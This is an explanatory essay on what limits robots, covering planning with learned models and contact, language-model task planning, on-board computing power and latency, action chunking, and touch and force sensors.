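AlphaGo needed the rules of Go to work out what each move would do. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned a model to use in place of the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it to predict only what the search needs, such as rewards and the likely winner, rather than the appearance of the board. MuZero matched the best earlier program at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

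MuZero seems more relevant to robots because, like them, it has to plan without being given the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that the need for rules or an accurate simulator had kept this kind of planning out of robotics, and hoped that learned models would change that. But searching further ahead helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go, and stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because its model of the video games was less accurate. MuZero also trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game. Computers got through this in 12 hours, but it would take more than ten years at normal speed, and nobody can speed up a physical robot's practice in the same way.

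### Why success at Go does not carry over

Robots face planning difficulties that Go programs don't. In Go, a stone stays where the player puts it, both players can see the whole board, and a program can explore a losing line of play and then abandon it. A robot that pushes a mug doesn't know exactly how far the mug will slide, can't see what is behind it, and can't undo the push if the mug falls off the shelf.

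Physics simulators let a robot's software try out actions safely, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator's model of the real objects. In *Robotics*, a 2023 survey of the field, Majumdar lists better models of contact as an open problem for both learned policies and conventional planners. Another is planning that allows for errors in perception. Engineers of the deployed robots in the survey often avoid these problems by making the robots' surroundings more predictable. Amazon's engineers, for example, measured the behaviour of their suction cups closely enough to plan the suction and the arm's path together, so that a box doesn't fly off while the arm is moving.

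HERB's designers tried to shield planning from uncertainty. Each planner worked from a static snapshot of the room, though some also used statistical models to simulate uncertainty. While the arm moved, separate software handled any differences between the snapshot and the actual room. Today's planners are fast enough to replan from a new snapshot many times a second. This helps if a person walks past or the arm drifts off course, but a new snapshot doesn't show how slippery a mug is.

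### Sliding a book out of a tight row

A book in a tight row touches the shelf, the books on either side, and eventually the robot's finger. Each pair of surfaces can be apart, stuck together or sliding. If N is the force pressing them together, F is the friction between them and μ measures how rough they are, the equations for each case are different:

- **Apart:** N = 0 and F = 0.
- **Stuck:** the surfaces move together, and F takes whatever value prevents slipping, up to μN.
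- **Sliding:** F = μN, in the direction that opposes the motion.

The equations that predict the book's motion change whenever a surface touches, slips or lets go. Each contact can hold, slip or separate, so four contacts have 3⁴, or 81, combinations. A plan with five stages has 81⁵, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of these combinations. Geometry rules out many of them, but each extra contact with a finger or neighbouring book triples the number of combinations at every stage.

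The motion planners described so far treat all contact except the final grasp as a failure, so they would never find the best methods for this task. *Trixi the Librarian* (2022) describes a robot that places a finger on top of a book and pulls to tilt it outwards, so that a second gripper can grasp the exposed part and pull the book free. The robot also has to push neighbouring books aside when it puts a book back if the gap is too narrow. *Recasting Classical Motion Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2025) tackles this problem by modelling the row of books as a set of springs.

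Trajectory optimisation has trouble here too, because until the finger touches the book, small changes to the finger's path don't move the book and so don't show which changes would help. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (Pang, Suh and colleagues, 2022) smooths out the sudden change at contact by replacing the exact prediction f(x) with its average over slightly different situations, E[f(x + w)], where w is a small random shift. In the smoothed version, the finger seems to push the book from a short distance away, which gives the software a direction to follow.

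"Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models" combines RRT, a sampling-based planner, with a smoothed model of contact that in effect averages over many possible contacts. The method took about a minute to plan tasks such as turning an object in a robot hand, even though such a hand can have trillions of contact combinations. The paper also argues that reinforcement learning copes well with contact partly because its random trials have the same averaging effect.

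Other researchers now search the contact sequences directly. *Contact-Rich Motion Planning via GPU-Parallel Mode Evaluation* (Li and Chalvatzaki, 2026) describes a program that tests thousands of sequences at once on a graphics chip, then tries variations on the best ones. The program's rules allow 36,465 sequences for pushing a T-shaped block into place, and more than half a million for flipping an L-shaped block with two arms. In the flipping task, the program could test only a small fraction of the sequences, but its plans worked in 80% of attempts on real robots. *Contact Modes Are Strata* (Kyaw and Kelly, 2026) describes a planner that turned a cube in a simulated robot hand after planning for a few seconds, with no contact sequence given in advance.

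Faster search can't determine how slippery the book is, however. Suppose the neighbouring books resist with a force of 4 newtons, and two fingertips pinch the spine with 5 newtons each. Friction lets the fingers pull the book with at most 2 × μ × 5 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction, so μ must be at least 0.4. If the cover is glossy and μ is only 0.3, the fingers slip, no matter how many sequences the planner considered. Pressing with 7 newtons per finger would have worked, but the robot can't determine that until its touch sensors detect the slip or its camera shows that the book hasn't moved.

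*Learning to Detect Slip through Tactile Estimation of the Contact Force Field* (2023) describes a robot without slip detection that lost its grip while pulling a book from a shelf. With a touch sensor and software to interpret its readings, the robot tightened its grip when the book began to slip and pulled it out, although the software judged the state of the grip correctly only 72% of the time.

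A planner can allow for some uncertainty by considering several possible worlds. If each of ten books may be either loose or stuck, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, and a good plan might begin by tugging a few books to see which are loose. This turns uncertainty into a larger search, which faster computers can help with. But it works only for possibilities that the programmer or the training data included. If neither included glued books, the robot will keep tugging at a book that is glued in place. Another approach, which *Physics-Informed Eikonal Caging for Whole-Arm Manipulation Planning* (2026) recommends, is to choose plans that work even if the predictions are somewhat wrong.

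### Choosing the order of actions

To fetch a mug from behind a bowl, a robot must also choose what to move first. Task and motion planning combines this choice with the search for paths. A programmer describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what it changes. Picking up the mug, for example, requires an empty hand and a clear path to it. The task planner generates a sequence, such as moving the bowl and then taking the mug. The motion planner looks for grasps, places to put things down and paths that make the sequence possible. If there is nowhere to put the bowl, the task planner tries a different sequence.

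This search used to be slow because most sequences fail on some geometric detail. cuTAMP, a recent planner, tests thousands of combinations of grasps and positions at once on a graphics chip, though it doesn't model the forces of contact. *TiPToP*, the modular system whose developers traced its failures, plans the same way, and its planner rarely ran out of time.

Writing descriptions of actions for everything in a home would take a very long time. Language models already contain a lot of this knowledge, such as that wiping up a spill requires a sponge. In 2022 Google researchers built SayCan, which used a language model to choose steps for a robot with a fixed list of skills. For each skill, the language model estimated how likely it was to be a useful next step. A second learned model estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot was. SayCan multiplied the two numbers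 and chose the skill with the highest product. If someone asked for a mug on a shelf across the room, "pick up the mug" would be useful but not yet possible, so SayCan would choose "go to the shelf" first.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. These figures may overstate how well other robots of the time could plan, because SayCan chose from a short list of skills and the researchers had trained the robot on each one.

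SayCan's language model didn't take camera images as input, but newer ones do. In 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 used one model to interpret the images and write out the steps, and a separate VLA to carry them out. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from the same year, used a single network to write the next step in words and then produce the movements. These systems can change the plan when they detect a problem, whereas HERB's programmers had to write each recovery by hand. Robots that use them aren't yet dependable. In the tests Playground described in November 2026, the best general-purpose language model completed only a tenth of the hardest tasks, though such results don't separate bad plans from bad movements.

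### Tasks that take longer than a few minutes

Longer tasks give a robot more chances to fail. If a robot succeeds at each step of a 50-step task 95% of the time, it has only an 8% chance of finishing without a mistake. If it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, its chance of finishing rises to 88%. Noticing mistakes and planning around them can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in each skill. Retrying works only for mistakes the robot can undo, such as a missed grasp, and not for a smashed plate.

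The robot must also remember what it has done. Its sensors can produce a terabyte of data a day, far too much to feed back into a model. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's most recent model could remember up to 15 minutes by summarising earlier observations as text. That is short for a job such as assembling kitchen cabinets, and a summary may leave out a detail that matters later, such as where the robot put a particular screw.

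In January 2026 Benjie Holson published a second list of challenges for robots. He labelled two of them, taking out a home's rubbish and frying an egg, as "long horizon". Neither takes a person more than five minutes. More than seven months later, the newsletter Understanding AI said it knew of no announced solution to any task on the list, though the startup Skild AI said in August that its model could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video.

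Results on household benchmarks are similar. BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark led by Stanford researchers, simulates 1,000 everyday activities. Its 2025 contest used 50 of them, many of which took several minutes, and gave entrants 10,000 recorded demonstrations. The winning policy scored about 26%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. That result is a year old, and newer policies may do better. Simulated robots don't overheat or wear out, so those hardware faults can't explain the low score, but clumsy grasping could explain it as much as poor planning.

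Some companies expect others to solve the planning problem. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robot companies should concentrate on skills lasting five to ten minutes, and that general-purpose AI companies would handle longer plans. This is plausible, given how quickly language models have improved at long software tasks. Understanding AI objects that people often change their overall plan because of something they learn during one step, and that this is harder if separate models handle the plan and the steps. A person who finds a stripped screw while assembling a cabinet will put off attaching the door. If the model that moves the arm reports only that the step failed, the planner can't make that decision.

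### Whether planning still limits robots

P2 is nearly true as a claim about size. Robots can find paths among rigid objects in known positions within milliseconds, even for bodies with 10⁶⁰ configurations, and can usually put a short list of familiar actions in a workable order. Contact still creates more sequences than a planner can check one by one, but recent methods solve some of these problems in seconds.

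P2 is false as a claim about uncertainty. Robots still plan badly when they can't predict what will happen when they touch something, and they lose track of long tasks. Losing track is a software failure, so it counts against the conclusion that hardware is the main limit. The slipping book is less clear, because the robot needed both a sensor to detect the slip and software to respond to it.

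## Computing power for training and on board

P4 is the premise that robot hardware falls short of what useful tasks need. That hardware includes motors and batteries, which have improved slowly, and computers, which have become vastly faster and cheaper. If a lack of computing power was what held robots back, they should have been catching up since the 1990s.

### Moravec's argument

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that slow computers had held robots back for decades. Computers improved about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines and more of them, so each program still ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), enough for a robot to follow a white line. After 1990, the computing power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots began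 to drive long distances and find their way along office corridors.

Moravec estimated what human-level performance would need by comparing the eye's retina with computer vision:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
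3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec expected cheap computers to reach this level in the 2020s. The third step, scaling up by volume, is the least certain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that he had once scaled up by the number of neurons instead, which gave a figure ten times lower.

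The AI pioneer John McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser, did not accept that computers set the pace. He thought that existing machines were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. The economist Robin Hanson raised another difficulty in a published exchange with Moravec. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, he pointed out, a funder could speed it up by buying supercomputers for a few researchers and firing the rest (Hanson and Moravec, 1998).

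Robot computers have reached Moravec's figure by most ways of counting. One of the most powerful is Nvidia's Jetson Thor T5000, a 10 by 9 cm module.

| Type of arithmetic on the T5000 | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit numbers | 8.1 × 10¹² | 0.08 times |
| 16-bit numbers, on circuits for neural networks | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 times |
| 4-bit numbers, on the same circuits | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 10 times |
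| 4-bit numbers, skipping zeros | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 21 times |

The last row is the headline figure in NVIDIA's datasheet. These operations are not quite equivalent to Moravec's instructions, but his forecast of computing power was remarkably good. Robots have still not become as capable as people. Moravec's estimate assumed very efficient programs, which nobody has written. He also expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough for finding three-dimensional objects in clutter. An ordinary laptop exceeds that, yet the most accurate pose-estimation software of 2024 took 25 seconds per image and still made mistakes.

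Moravec did not think computing speed was sufficient. In his exchange with Hanson, he wrote that human intuition also requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge, which a robot would have to get from programmers or training data.

### What faster chips changed

Speed can matter a great deal even when a program recognises nothing new. The vision program at Willow Garage went from 13 seconds an image to 60 images a second on a graphics chip. A robot rolling at half a metre per second would travel 6.5 metres while the slow version processed an image and less than a centimetre while the fast one did, so only the fast version could guide a moving robot.

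Software still mattered more than computing power to Willow Garage's staff. One of them told the Foresight Institute's writer that they never debated whether to hire another person or put a bigger computer on the robot. The writer thought faster chips would matter indirectly, by making cruder but more robust methods practical. Moravec's navigation programs had already used such a method. They divided the surroundings into a grid and accumulated evidence about whether each cell was empty, which took far more computation than earlier methods but failed less often.

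The neural networks later used in vision also depended on faster chips. A robot with 1998's computers could not have run them, so part of the improvement attributed to better algorithms came from better hardware.

### Computing power for training

Training a policy takes far more computation than running it, but the training can be done in a data centre before the robot starts work. In 1998, Moravec suggested that big computers at the factory would do the learning and copy the results into many robots with modest processors. A shortage of training computers would therefore limit robots even if their own hardware were adequate.

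The research group Epoch AI compared the computation used to train robot manipulation models with that used to train the largest AI models of any kind. It found 26 manipulation models that had worked on real robots and fitted a trend to the 14 leading ones. In August 2025, the training computation on this trend was about 1% of that on the trend for the largest models.

Individual models give very different ratios:

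| Robot model or trend | Operations | Compared with | Operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot trend, August 2025 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Frontier trend | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 1% |
| GR00T-N1.5 (Nvidia) | 5.8 × 10²³ | Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.12% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 6.1 × 10²² | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.012% |
| PaLM-SayCan (Google, 2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

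The robot trend is about 1% of the frontier trend, but GR00T-N1.5 used only 0.12% as much training computation as Grok 4, because it was at about a third of the robot trend and Grok 4 was at about 2.5 times the frontier trend. The robot trend is high partly because of SayCan, which used Google's largest language model unchanged. Epoch AI includes that model's computation because it counts everything that went into any model affecting the robot's actions. Training specifically for robots used much less computation. The largest such effort that Epoch AI could estimate took about 10²³ operations, or 0.02% of Grok 4's total.

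However, the figures leave out computation used to generate training data. Nvidia used its Cosmos video-generation models to make data for an earlier version of GR00T, and the largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Epoch AI also omitted many models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because their developers had published too little for an estimate.

The table ends in July 2025, and the ratio may have changed greatly since then, but the open models that researchers commonly use have stayed small. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open vision-language-action models from 2025 and 2026, all with 0.45 billion to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. A model's size doesn't determine how much computation its training used, but much larger training runs usually produce larger models.

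Robot developers may use little computing power because they can't afford more, or because more wouldn't help. Epoch AI favours the second explanation, since many of the strongest robot models come from companies that train much larger models for other purposes. That argument works for Google and Nvidia, but is less convincing for a startup such as Physical Intelligence. Epoch AI concluded from experts' opinions that a shortage of robot data was a key constraint. It did not test the effect of training the same policy on the same data with ten times the computation.

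If Epoch AI is right, training compute is not the bottleneck now, because increasing it alone would achieve little. It could still become one, since a developer that suddenly obtained much more data could immediately spend far more on training, and Epoch AI suggests that robots might then improve quickly. Computing power can also supply some of the missing data through simulation, so the limits on data and computing power aren't completely separate. A policy that must run on the robot can't be too large, which gives developers another reason to keep training runs small.

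### The latency budget

A robot's computer has to produce movements while the world keeps changing, and some jobs allow it more time than others. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) describes a humanoid's software as layers: controlling the motors requires the shortest delays, recognising objects and planning movements can take slightly longer, and reasoning about a whole task can take longer still.

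A policy that sends 50 commands a second has 20 milliseconds for each. If every command required a new image, the robot would have to capture the image, send it to the computer, run the model and pass the result to the motors within that time. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) points out that the total delay also varies, because networks slow down and other programs compete for the chip.

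A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 cm in 100 ms. The table shows how far it travels during other delays, and how far a dropped mug falls in the same time.

| Delay | Hand moving at 1 m/s | Falling mug |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 2 cm | 0.2 cm |
| 44 ms | 4.4 cm | 1 cm |
| 100 ms | 10 cm | 5 cm |
| 318 ms | 32 cm | 50 cm |

The robot commanded the movement itself, so if nothing else changes it can predict where its hand will be, and the 10 cm need not be an error. The delay matters when something unexpected happens, such as a person bumping the table, and this is one reason robots work slowly. If a robot takes 100 ms to respond and must stop within 1 cm after such an event, it can move at no more than 10 cm per second, even if it brakes instantly.

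### How long a model takes to run

Xu and colleagues timed their 18 models on the Jetson Thor before applying any optional improvements. A single run took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation, and it mattered less than how many times the model had to repeat its calculations to produce a set of movements.

The slowest model, VLA-0, writes its movements as text, one small piece at a time. For each piece, the chip must read almost all of the model's 3.75 billion parameters from memory, or about 7.5 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. The Thor's memory delivers 273 GB a second, so each piece takes at least 27 ms, and the 208 pieces take about 5.7 seconds. Reading from memory therefore accounts for most of the 6.3 seconds that Xu and colleagues measured. GR00T N1.7, a model of similar size, starts with a random sequence of movements and refines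 the whole sequence over a few passes. It finished in 119 ms.

In VLA-0's case, faster arithmetic would barely help, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that reason in words before acting. They ran only 1.4 times as fast on the Thor as on its predecessor, the Jetson Orin, although the Thor could do five times as much arithmetic. According to *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), the Orin's memory delivers about 203 GB a second, so the Thor's is only about 1.3 times as fast. Models that repeat fewer steps benefit more from the newer chip. Maheshwari reports that in Nvidia's own tests, two early versions of GR00T ran 2.5 and 2.7 times as fast on the Thor.

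Better software on the same chip made a larger difference. Xu and colleagues cut π0.5's running time from 318 to 44 ms in three steps:

- Compiling the whole model into one program, so that the processor no longer had to launch about 13,000 small operations separately, made it 2.5 times as fast.
- Replacing the standard software with a version that combined many of those operations made it another 1.8 times as fast.
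- Storing the parameters as 4-bit numbers, which take less time to read from memory, added a further factor of 1.6.

The faster versions produced slightly different movements, and compiling could occasionally change a command to open or close the gripper. Only two of the 18 models had the complete set of improvements. But a sevenfold gain on one chip is larger than the Thor's advantage over the Orin in any of these tests, so a slow robot may not need a better computer.

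Some of the remaining delay was also avoidable. After similar improvements to GR00T N1.7, preparing images and text on the CPU took 39% of the model's 46 ms delay, the largest share. A third of that preparation time was spent waking idle parts of the CPU. Memory speed, however, limited the steps that refined the movements, and only new hardware or a different model could change that.

### Power draw

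The T5000 draws between 40 and 130 watts, depending on its configuration. At full power it would use about one kilowatt-hour over an eight-hour shift, from the same battery that powers the motors.

In July 2026 Nvidia announced the T3000, a module with less than half the T5000's advertised arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth of 273 GB a second. Verdict's *Nvidia announces Jetson T3000 and T2000 edge AI modules* reports Nvidia's claim that the T3000 is about half the size of the T5000, uses about half the power and runs models at similar speeds. The Indian Express' *Nvidia unveils Jetson Thor T3000, T2000 modules to accelerate robotics* says these include vision-language-action models. Nvidia expects to sell the T3000 from early 2027. If its claim is right, much of the T5000's arithmetic speed goes unused when it runs these models.

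### Predicting several movements at once

Most current policies predict a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the whole model runs again on new camera images. π0.5 predicts 50 movements of 20 ms each, or one second of motion. A 100 ms calculation spread over 50 movements averages 2 ms per movement.

With this method, 10 of the 19 set-ups that Xu and colleagues tested on the Thor produced movements as fast as a simulated robot carried them out, at 20 a second. VLA-0 was much slower, taking 6.3 seconds to produce eight movements.

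A robot that makes many movements between pictures acts on old information. If it takes a new picture after every 25 movements, at 50 movements a second, it may not detect a slipping mug for half a second, and then it still has to calculate a response.

### Computing while moving

A robot can stop at the end of each sequence of movements and wait for the next one. If each pause lasts 90 ms and follows half a second of movement, the robot spends about 15% of its time waiting. Adding 200 ms to each pause raises this to 37%.

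The alternative is to calculate the next sequence of actions while the current one is still running, but the two may be incompatible. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that is passing above an obstacle when a new sequence directs it below. Switching between the sequences jerks the arm, and averaging them could send it into the obstacle.

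One solution, real-time chunking, treats the problem like filling in a missing part of a picture. On the robot tested, calculating a sequence of movements took about 110 ms, including the time to contact a nearby computer, so the first six movements of each new sequence would be out of date by the time it arrived. The software fixes those six to match what the robot is already doing, then generates the rest to follow on smoothly. It keeps fairly close to the old plan at first and allows larger changes further ahead.

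Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on a two-armed robot in six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. The experiment, including tests of the comparison methods, took 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. When they added artificial delays of 100 and 200 ms, real-time chunking worked as well as it did without them, while a method that made the robot stop and wait became steadily less productive. Another method, which averaged overlapping sequences, made the arms shake so much under the added delays that the safety system shut them down.

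The robot finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking than with stopping and waiting, even when the pauses weren't counted, apparently because it made fewer mistakes and retried less often. So some failures that looked like clumsiness came from how the software handled delay.

A robot can move smoothly and still react slowly. *FASTER* (2026) argues that earlier work on real-time control concentrated on removing pauses and often neglected how soon a robot responds to a change. Real-time chunking lets a robot keep moving during the 110 ms it takes to calculate, but the robot can't respond any sooner to a picture it has just taken.

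### Pairing a large model with a small one

Another approach uses a large model to interpret the scene and instructions a few times a second, and a small, fast model to produce the movements. The small model can react to new sensor readings without waiting for the large one. Black and colleagues note that this design needs its own training method and limits the size of the small model. If the small model can't handle a situation, its speed won't help until the large model has produced a new plan.

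*VLA-ULAP* (2026) describes a system that alternates between a large model on a remote computer and a very small one on the robot. The large model took 289 ms and 40 joules per run, even on a powerful workstation graphics card. The small one took 21 ms and 0.12 joules on a low-cost robot computer. At ten runs a second, the small model would draw about 1.2 watts.

### Using computers elsewhere

A robot can also send its camera images to a faster computer and receive movement commands in return. STAIR and HERB already relied on off-board computers before 2010.

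*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) used a mathematical model of performance to calculate the delays when a robot's computing is done on board or remotely. A consumer graphics card connected by WiFi responded sooner than a Thor computer on the robot, even with communication time included. A data-centre chip was also faster than the Thor, even over a 5G mobile connection or from a cloud service with a fast network. The on-board computer was faster only if the connection was slow, such as 4G, or the data centre was far away. Real networks are less regular than the modelled ones.

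Off-board computing saves weight and battery power, and several robots can share one machine. But a robot that loses its connection while lifting a pan of hot water needs enough computing power of its own to put the pan down safely. Some owners may also object to a robot sending pictures of their home to a company's servers.

### When on-board computing is the limit

Black and colleagues came close to directly testing whether latency is the bottleneck. They kept the robot, model and tasks the same and increased only the delay. With suitable software, adding 200 ms had no measurable effect on productivity. A faster computer would remove at most about 110 ms, so it is unlikely to help much with folding laundry or plugging in cables.

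That result doesn't extend to every task. The arms in those trials could safely hold still while waiting, but a robot catching a ball or recovering its balance can't. Black and colleagues also tested 12 simulated tasks involving throwing, catching and balancing, with delays of up to four control steps. Real-time chunking again did best, and its lead over the other methods grew with the delay. For tasks like these, a robot needs a fast onboard controller, although the controller can be much smaller than a vision-language-action model.

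On-board computers could become a more serious limit if better policies require much larger models. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored as 4-bit numbers, takes up 50 GB, and the Thor would need about 180 ms to read it from memory once. *Characterizing VLA Models* simulated models of up to this size on hypothetical robot computers with much faster memory, and the models still fell well short of 10 runs a second. A robot with a good connection could run such a model on a remote computer, but one working in a mine or on a farm with poor reception would have to use a smaller model.

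## Touch and force sensing

A faster computer can't make up for information a robot never collects. When a hand closes around a mug, the fingers hide the points of contact, and a camera may not show that the grip is poor until the mug starts to move. Yet most robots rely entirely on cameras and measurements of their own joint positions, according to *How robots sense the world*, an issue of a newsletter on robot learning. If skilled handling requires touch, their lack of touch sensing is strong evidence for P4, the premise that robot hardware falls short.

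### Brooks's case against learning from video

In September 2025 Brooks argued that the humanoid robots then in development would not become dexterous, despite the huge sums that investors were spending to train them. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
2. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to capture each signal and prepare it for learning.
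3. Nobody has developed equivalent methods for touch.
4. Video of people's hands, which the robot makers Figure and Tesla planned to train on, leaves touch out. Training on it therefore won't produce dexterity.

Brooks cites research on the human hand to show that dexterity depends on touch. The hand's hairless skin contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Merkel complexes respond to gentle indentation, which helps people feel shapes and textures. Meissner corpuscles detect the faint vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Ruffini endings respond when the skin stretches, and Pacinian corpuscles detect deeper vibrations. Other nerve endings, in the muscles and tendons, measure how far a muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

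Brooks also points to two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles with the match she finally grasps. The task takes her four times as long.

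This was one person doing one task. Without fingertip touch she was much slower and less sure, but she still lit the match, and she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand. Some much older machines also suggest that people can manage without fingertip touch. Lepora (2025), in *Tactile Robotics*, describes mechanical arms, first built in 1948, that let people handle radioactive material from a distance. Metal tapes connected the operator's grips to the remote grippers and passed forces back, but not the detailed pattern of contact that skin provides. A film from the 1950s shows one of these manipulators putting a cigarette in a secretary's mouth, striking a match and lighting it.

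### Whether touch needs a format of its own

Brooks's more original claim is that machine learning from speech, images and text builds on what people had already learned about each. Telephone engineers worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs, and speech software still cuts sound into short frames and splits them into frequency bands before any learning begins. Writing turned language into symbols, which language models break into about 50,000 standard pieces. Image networks receive pixels in the same arrangement as the scene, and their sliding filters imitate structures that biologists found in the brains of cats and monkeys. But people have never had a technology for recording touch, sending it elsewhere and playing it back.

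One objection is that image networks learned from nearly raw input, since a grid of pixels is close to what a camera's chip measures. These networks overtook SIFT and other hand-designed methods, which prepared images far more thoroughly. Many newer networks, known as vision transformers, also do without the sliding filters. A network might likewise learn from raw pressure readings without much help from engineers.

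This objection weakens the claim that learning needs elaborate preparation, but images had two other advantages over touch. Almost any two cameras produce similar pictures, whereas touch sensors vary so much that recordings from one often don't suit another. People had also already put billions of pictures online, and no comparable archive of touch recordings exists.

In *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton disputes a different part of Brooks's argument. He writes that everyone in the field already knows touch matters. Figure's newest robot at the time had touch sensors in its hands, and the NEO humanoid from the startup 1X could estimate forces from the tendons that move its joints. Paxton adds that a wrist camera can provide some of the same information, for instance by showing a soft object deform. His examples suggest that companies were not relying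 on video as completely as Brooks feared, although a robot's policy may not make good use of its touch sensors.

### How touch sensors work

A force-torque sensor, often fitted in a robot's wrist, measures the total push and twist passing through one point, as three components of force and three of torque. A tactile sensor covers a surface and measures how contact varies across it. If a mug's handle presses on the edge of a fingertip, the wrist sensor measures how hard it presses, and the tactile sensor also measures where.

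*How robots sense the world* and EE World's *How is the sense of touch being integrated into humanoid robots?* describe several kinds of tactile sensor. The main ones work as follows:

| Type | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based | A camera inside the finger films dents in a soft, lit gel pad | Very fine detail | Bulky and slower; the gel wears out |
| Magnetic | A chip measures the changing field as magnets in a rubber skin move | Thin and cheap | Other magnetic fields disturb it |
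| Resistive | Pressure changes a material's electrical resistance | Simple and cheap | Readings drift |
| Capacitive | Pressure brings two conductive layers closer, changing how much charge they hold | Can cover large areas | Less suited to fine gripping |
| Piezoelectric | Squeezing a crystal or special plastic produces a voltage | Fast enough to detect vibration | The signal fades under steady pressure |

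Camera-based sensors can distinguish finer detail than a human fingertip. New Atlas' *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* reports that the Chinese company Agilink uses them in a hand whose fingertips detect deformations of 0.08 mm. In a company video, the hand, trained by a master embroiderer, splits silk thread into strands, threads a needle and stitches. The article gives no success rate.

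Other sensors are coarser. XELA Robotics planned to shrink the sensing points on its skin from about 4 mm across to 2.5 mm in 2026, according to I-Connect007. The startup Tacta spaces its sensors 1 mm apart, The Robot Report says, which is about 100 per square centimetre. A hand that Changingtek Robotics (2026) sells for recording training data has 2.34 per square centimetre.

Speed varies just as widely. The Changingtek hand takes 30 readings a second, and a dropped mug falls about half a centimetre between the first two readings. Robotiq (2026) advertises a fingertip for its two-fingered gripper that checks for tiny slips 1,000 times a second and measures how force is spread across a grid of 28 sensing points. It went on sale in January 2026, so laboratories and factories can now buy a slip detector instead of building one.

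Touch sensors wear out because they rub against things. *Tactile Sensor Technology* (2026), a chapter of an online survey, describes magnetic skins that cost less than $6, last for more than 50,000 contacts and take 12 seconds to replace. A hand that gripped something every ten seconds would reach 50,000 contacts in about 17 eight-hour days. At the same rate, the mechanical parts of Tacta's hand would take 28 years to reach the 30 million cycles the company claims for them. Tacta therefore designs its fingertips as replaceable parts. Cheap replacements make wear tolerable, but a new or worn skin may respond differently from the one used to train the policy, so the robot may need recalibrating.

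### Touchlab and Shadow Robot

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded an attempt to make touch sensing dependable enough for other engineers to build on. Touchlab worked with Shadow Robot to fit TACTO, Touchlab's electronic skin, to the fingertips of Shadow's many-jointed robot hand. In ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, explains that a sensing surface must be soft, because a rigid one changes the force it is meant to measure. The surface must also be durable and consistent, which is harder to achieve when it is soft.

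In one experiment, Touchlab used an AI model to help a robot hold melting ice, which becomes harder to grip as its surface changes. Hussein concluded that useful slip detection may not always need the most elaborate hardware or extremely fast readings. The skin also kept working at a robotics conference in June 2026, where different people used it in repeated demonstrations in a busy hall. That is a modest test of durability, but many laboratory sensors would struggle with it.

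Neither result shows how reliably the hand can do useful work. Shadow's director, Rich Walker, suggested testing that by having a robot unscrew lids from bottles of different sizes, materials and conditions. He thinks a robot might manage one lid in a carefully arranged demonstration, but unscrewing all of them reliably would be real progress. Hussein listed building models that interpret touch across different objects and tasks as one of the problems still to solve.

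### Force control with an imaginary spring

Touch readings are useful only if the robot can adjust how hard it pushes. For more than 40 years, roboticists have done this by programming an arm to behave as if an imaginary spring and shock absorber connected it to a target:

force = stiffness × position error − damping × velocity

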